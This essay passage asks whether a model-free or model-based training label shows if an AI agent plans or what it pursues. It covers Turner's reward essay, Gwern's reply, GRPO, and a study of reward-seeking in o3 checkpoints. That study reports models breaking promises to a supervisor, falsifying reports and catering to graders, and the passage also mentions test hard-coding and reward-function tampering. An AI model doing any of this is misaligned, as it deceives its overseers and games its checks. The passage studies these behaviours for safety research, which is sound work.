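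The Sokoban agent learned by model-free training but uses a model, so the label does not determine what a trained network does. Model-based training does not guarantee that an agent will use a model either. For example, an agent that looks up values in a table computed from a known model does not use that model when it acts. It is harder to find a counterexample among networks.

To show that a network has no model, one would have to rule out every form a model might take. Poor performance on new problems suggests that a model is missing, but it can have other causes. An ordinary convolutional network failed on most of the new 16 by 16 maps that Tamar and colleagues used, but a similar network in *An investigation of model-free planning* solved 90% of even larger maps after ten million steps.

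| | The trained network uses a model when acting | The trained network does not use a model when acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-free training** | Documented: the DRC agent in Sokoban. Its weights encode the effects of pushes, and editing its plan changes its moves. | Disputed: the convolutional network that Tamar and colleagues trained on reward. It did badly on new maps, but nobody looked for a model inside it. |
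| **Model-based training** | Documented: MuZero with search in Go. It runs its dynamics function before every move, and the search improves its play. | Disputed: MuZero's policy acting alone. It does not need the dynamics function, but it may have learned to look ahead internally. |

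## What the label supports in arguments about AI safety

People who argue about the risks of an AI system often know how developers trained it but not what it computes, so they may treat the training algorithm as evidence about the trained system. A well-known dispute of this kind began with an essay by AI safety researcher Alex Turner. The essay is about what trained agents pursue, though people often discuss it alongside the question of whether those agents can plan.

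### Turner's claim about reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward will not become the main thing that sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agents value for its own sake. The essay opposes the view that such an agent will pursue reward as an end in itself, and might even seize control of whatever produces it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

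Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. In a policy gradient method, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the computations behind an action. Here, the reward strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that pressing the button produces reward, but training has never reinforced an interest in button presses. Turner adds that a robot that cares about tidiness could foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about and leave the room untidy, so it would decide not to press the button.

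This robot understands its own training and compares possible futures. Part of Turner's argument therefore assumes that networks trained by model-free algorithms can plan.

One objection is that Q-learning provably finds the policy with the highest reward, which might involve the button. Turner replies that such theorems require an agent to explore far more than any real agent could. Another objection is that training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects.

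In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay "addresses the model-free policy gradient setting", including PPO and REINFORCE. Turner expects the essay's main lessons to apply to reinforcement learning in general, but thinks the training setup will substantially affect what an agent values. This is weaker than the claim that model-free agents don't pursue reward and model-based ones do, which a reader could take from the note.

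### Gwern's reply

The forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reproduces a reply in which the writer Gwern Branwen objected that the claim fails even for model-free policy gradients. PPO might train a network that contains a model-based algorithm, and this inner algorithm might optimize reward. Conversely, a model-based training algorithm might produce a network that doesn't optimize reward.

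Gwern's example is a bandit whose arms swap after training. A simple network that has learned to pull the left arm keeps pulling it, while a recurrent network that takes its past rewards as input soon switches, even though its weights are frozen.

Gwern is right that a model-free algorithm can produce a planner, as the DRC agent in Sokoban shows. The bandit is weaker evidence because switching actions doesn't require planning. Gwern points out that a one-line rule could replace the recurrent network by repeating the last action if the sum of past rewards is high enough and switching otherwise. The bandit also has no task apart from getting reward, so we can't tell whether the network pursues reward itself or pursues the better arm and uses reward to identify it.

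Turner replied that the essay had analysed only the model-free case but that its lesson was more general. In Turner's view, a system optimizes reward if it chooses actions mainly by searching through their consequences and scoring them with the reward itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this, but Turner says that AlphaZero, which also searches, does not.

Another participant in the thread argues that AlphaZero does optimize reward, because its search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and winning earns the reward. They disagree about whether maximizing a learned estimate of reward counts as optimizing reward. Everyone agrees that AlphaZero is model-based, so the label cannot settle the disagreement.

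### Two separate inferences

The dispute involves two easily confused inferences from the training algorithm, one about whether a network plans and the other about what it pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* separates the underlying question of when a learned algorithm will be an optimizer from the question of what its objective will be.

Turner and Gwern both appeal to evolution, but for different purposes. Gwern observes that evolution produced people who plan, although evolution itself doesn't. Turner observes that people mostly care about things other than genetic fitness, which is what evolution selected for. Both are right. If we knew only how evolution works, we could not have inferred that people plan or what they want.

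An agent that plans can have reward, a tidy room or something else as its goal. By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer doesn't need to search or to represent reward, so an agent that acts entirely from habit could be one. The DRC agent plans, but its reward depended on getting boxes onto targets, so the Sokoban experiments cannot distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one whose goal is only to get the boxes onto the targets.

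Mistakes about planning also have different consequences from mistakes about goals. Someone who believes that a model-free system cannot foresee anything might not test it for strategic deception, which requires predicting how people will react. Someone who wrongly concludes that a system doesn't pursue reward might leave its reward function open to tampering. One participant in the thread considers the need to secure the reward function the most important practical question in the dispute.

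The thread also contains an example of the first inference. One answer places model-free reinforcement learning on the lowest of three levels of agency, along with habits. Agents that predict the outcomes of their actions start at the second level. But a later comment concedes that model-free systems can adapt their behaviour to a current goal if they generalize well enough, so the label is a poor guide to the abilities of a large network.

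### Language models

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then tune it with reinforcement learning, usually with policy gradient methods such as PPO or GRPO.

GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

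Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If two of four answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO then makes the correct answers (A = 1) more likely and the wrong ones (A = −1) less likely. People call it model-free because it uses no transition model.

While a language model is only writing an answer, the transitions are trivial. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the next state is the two joined together. The dynamics become unknown when the model runs a program, searches the web or waits for a person to reply.

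Pretraining can teach a model a lot about such dynamics. Knowing that glasses break helps it predict the next word in a story about someone dropping a glass on a stone floor, and knowing what computer commands do helps it predict a log of commands and their results. The second stage starts from the pretrained weights, but GRPO would be just as model-free if it started from random weights, so we can infer almost nothing from the label about what the model already knows.

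A model may still fail to use what it knows, as Luo and colleagues found when they tested language models on small grids.

One participant in the thread assumes that language models are model-free. Another strongly disagrees and believes they are model-based "even before RLHF/RLAIF", meaning before developers tune them with feedback from people or other AI systems. The first replies that the definition becomes murky outside classic reinforcement learning, and that it would be better to discuss which properties of a model lead to which behaviour.

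They could both be right, because the usual second stage of training uses a model-free algorithm, and a pretrained network is a model in Sutton and Barto's broad sense. We can't infer from either label whether an agent uses the network to predict consequences when choosing an action.

Pretraining also affects the second inference. In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws one of the original arguments, which held that training is unlikely to make reward an agent's main goal because the agent knows nothing about reward early in training. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about it that training can reinforce. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

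### Training language agents to predict

Some developers now deliberately train language agents to predict the results of their actions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, did this with a model of 2 billion parameters in three steps:

1. They continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) from records of agents at work. At randomly chosen steps, they inserted a summary of what happened later and an estimate of the chance of success, which another language model had supplied.
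2. They fine-tuned the agent to write such a prediction, in a fixed format, before each action.
3. They applied a version of GRPO that rewarded the agent for completing the task, for predicting events that then occurred, and for estimating its chances accurately.

For the estimates, the reward was I − (q − I)², where q is the agent's stated chance of success and I is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that states 80% gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails.

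Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on seven sets of questions that required searching Wikipedia. With standard GRPO in the last step, the average scores were:

| | Ordinary records in step 1 | Records with predictions added |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without writing a prediction | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Agent writes a prediction first | 47.0 | 49.1 |

Adding predictions to the records helped only agents that also wrote predictions before acting. The full method, with the extra rewards, scored 50.6. Zhang and colleagues also adapted earlier methods to their model. One, from *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), scored 48.4. Another, which like Meta's Code World Model (2025) predicts states but not the chance of success, scored 48.7.

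The differences are modest, and the results come from one small model. On competition mathematics, the full method averaged 29.5% correct, against 28.6% for the best method that used ordinary records. Zhang and colleagues also report that agents trained on the format alone often wrote predictions that looked plausible but were wrong.

The reinforcement learning step is still model-free by the test used to classify MR.Q, because it never updates the policy using a predicted state or reward. The agent's estimate of its chances does enter the update, but only as a value, much like the value function in an actor-critic method. But before every action, the trained agent writes down what it expects to happen. If those predictions influence its choices, the agent uses a model in a particularly visible way. The scores suggest they do, but a more direct test would be to replace a prediction with a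 false one and check whether the next action changes accordingly.

### Reward-seeking during training

Language models often find unintended ways to score well, for example by writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers instead of computing them. Many people call this reward hacking and take it as evidence that the models pursue reward. Turner argues in a follow-up that a model can exploit a badly specified task without caring about the reward signal. Turner also mentions an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter thinks that current models do optimize reward in "some very weak sense", because they try to complete the task as tests measure it rather than as people intended.

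*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and the paper defines reward-seeking as how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that follows its developers' intentions and one that follows the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that what the grader rewards conflicted with what the developers intend.

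Telling a model what the grader rewards does not work well, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. One model, for example, sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what the grader rewards. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on this information, so the models had no example to imitate.

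A belief about the grader alone was not enough. Early on, the researchers tested a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must want that style too. In the main experiments, each set of documents therefore described two parties with opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

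gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite

If a model used f 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Most of the comparisons use log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others.

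A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents taught the model either that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
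|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

All the checkpoints come from one run, so a label for the training method would presumably apply to each of them, but their sensitivity to the grader differed greatly. This is good evidence against inferring what a model pursues from the type of algorithm that trained it.

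It is weaker evidence against Turner's claim. In the honesty test, the late checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task, so it did not choose reward over the task. One example comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it does not show how often the model behaves this way. Their definition also covers models that please the grader only to protect some other goal.

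The late checkpoints might also have remembered the documents better. The small changes in the other gaps don't fully rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and OpenAI's leadership would show little gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the increase.

The researchers also checked the method on models with known preferences. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. For a model trained to please users, it gave the wrong answer on three of four evaluations, which they attribute mainly to its weak training. In a model trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points, and in another from 2 to 15.

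The main limitation is that the trend comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

### What an evaluator would have to measure

To find out whether a system plans, an evaluator would have to change the system's predictions and check whether its actions change to match. The evaluator could do this by editing activations in a small network, as in the Sokoban experiments, or by editing the prediction a language agent has written. Recovering a transition model from the system's behaviour would not be enough, because the evaluator could also recover one from the behaviour of a large enough lookup table.

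To find out what a system pursues, an evaluator needs situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions. There are more candidates than the task and the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that a focus on reward alone would miss similar motivations that are at least as plausible. For a coding agent, two situations could separate three possible goals:

| Goal | The tests contain a mistake | The agent can edit its recorded score |
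|---|---|---|
| A working program | Writes correct code, even if it fails the tests | Leaves the score alone |
| Passing the tests | Writes code that passes | Leaves the score alone |
| A high recorded score | Writes code that passes | Edits the score |

These predictions assume that the agent does not expect anyone to notice. An agent that pursues a high score but expects someone to check might leave the score alone. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that the agent could not plan would take this as evidence that it doesn't care about its score. Testing what an agent pursues therefore depends on knowing what it can predict.

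The results may also apply only to the kind of task tested, since a model could follow the grader when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. In a summary of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints during training as well as the finished model. If a test finds no reward-seeking, the evaluator also has to check that the model remembered the new belief during the task. The o3 models did not always remember it, even when they could state it correctly when asked directly.
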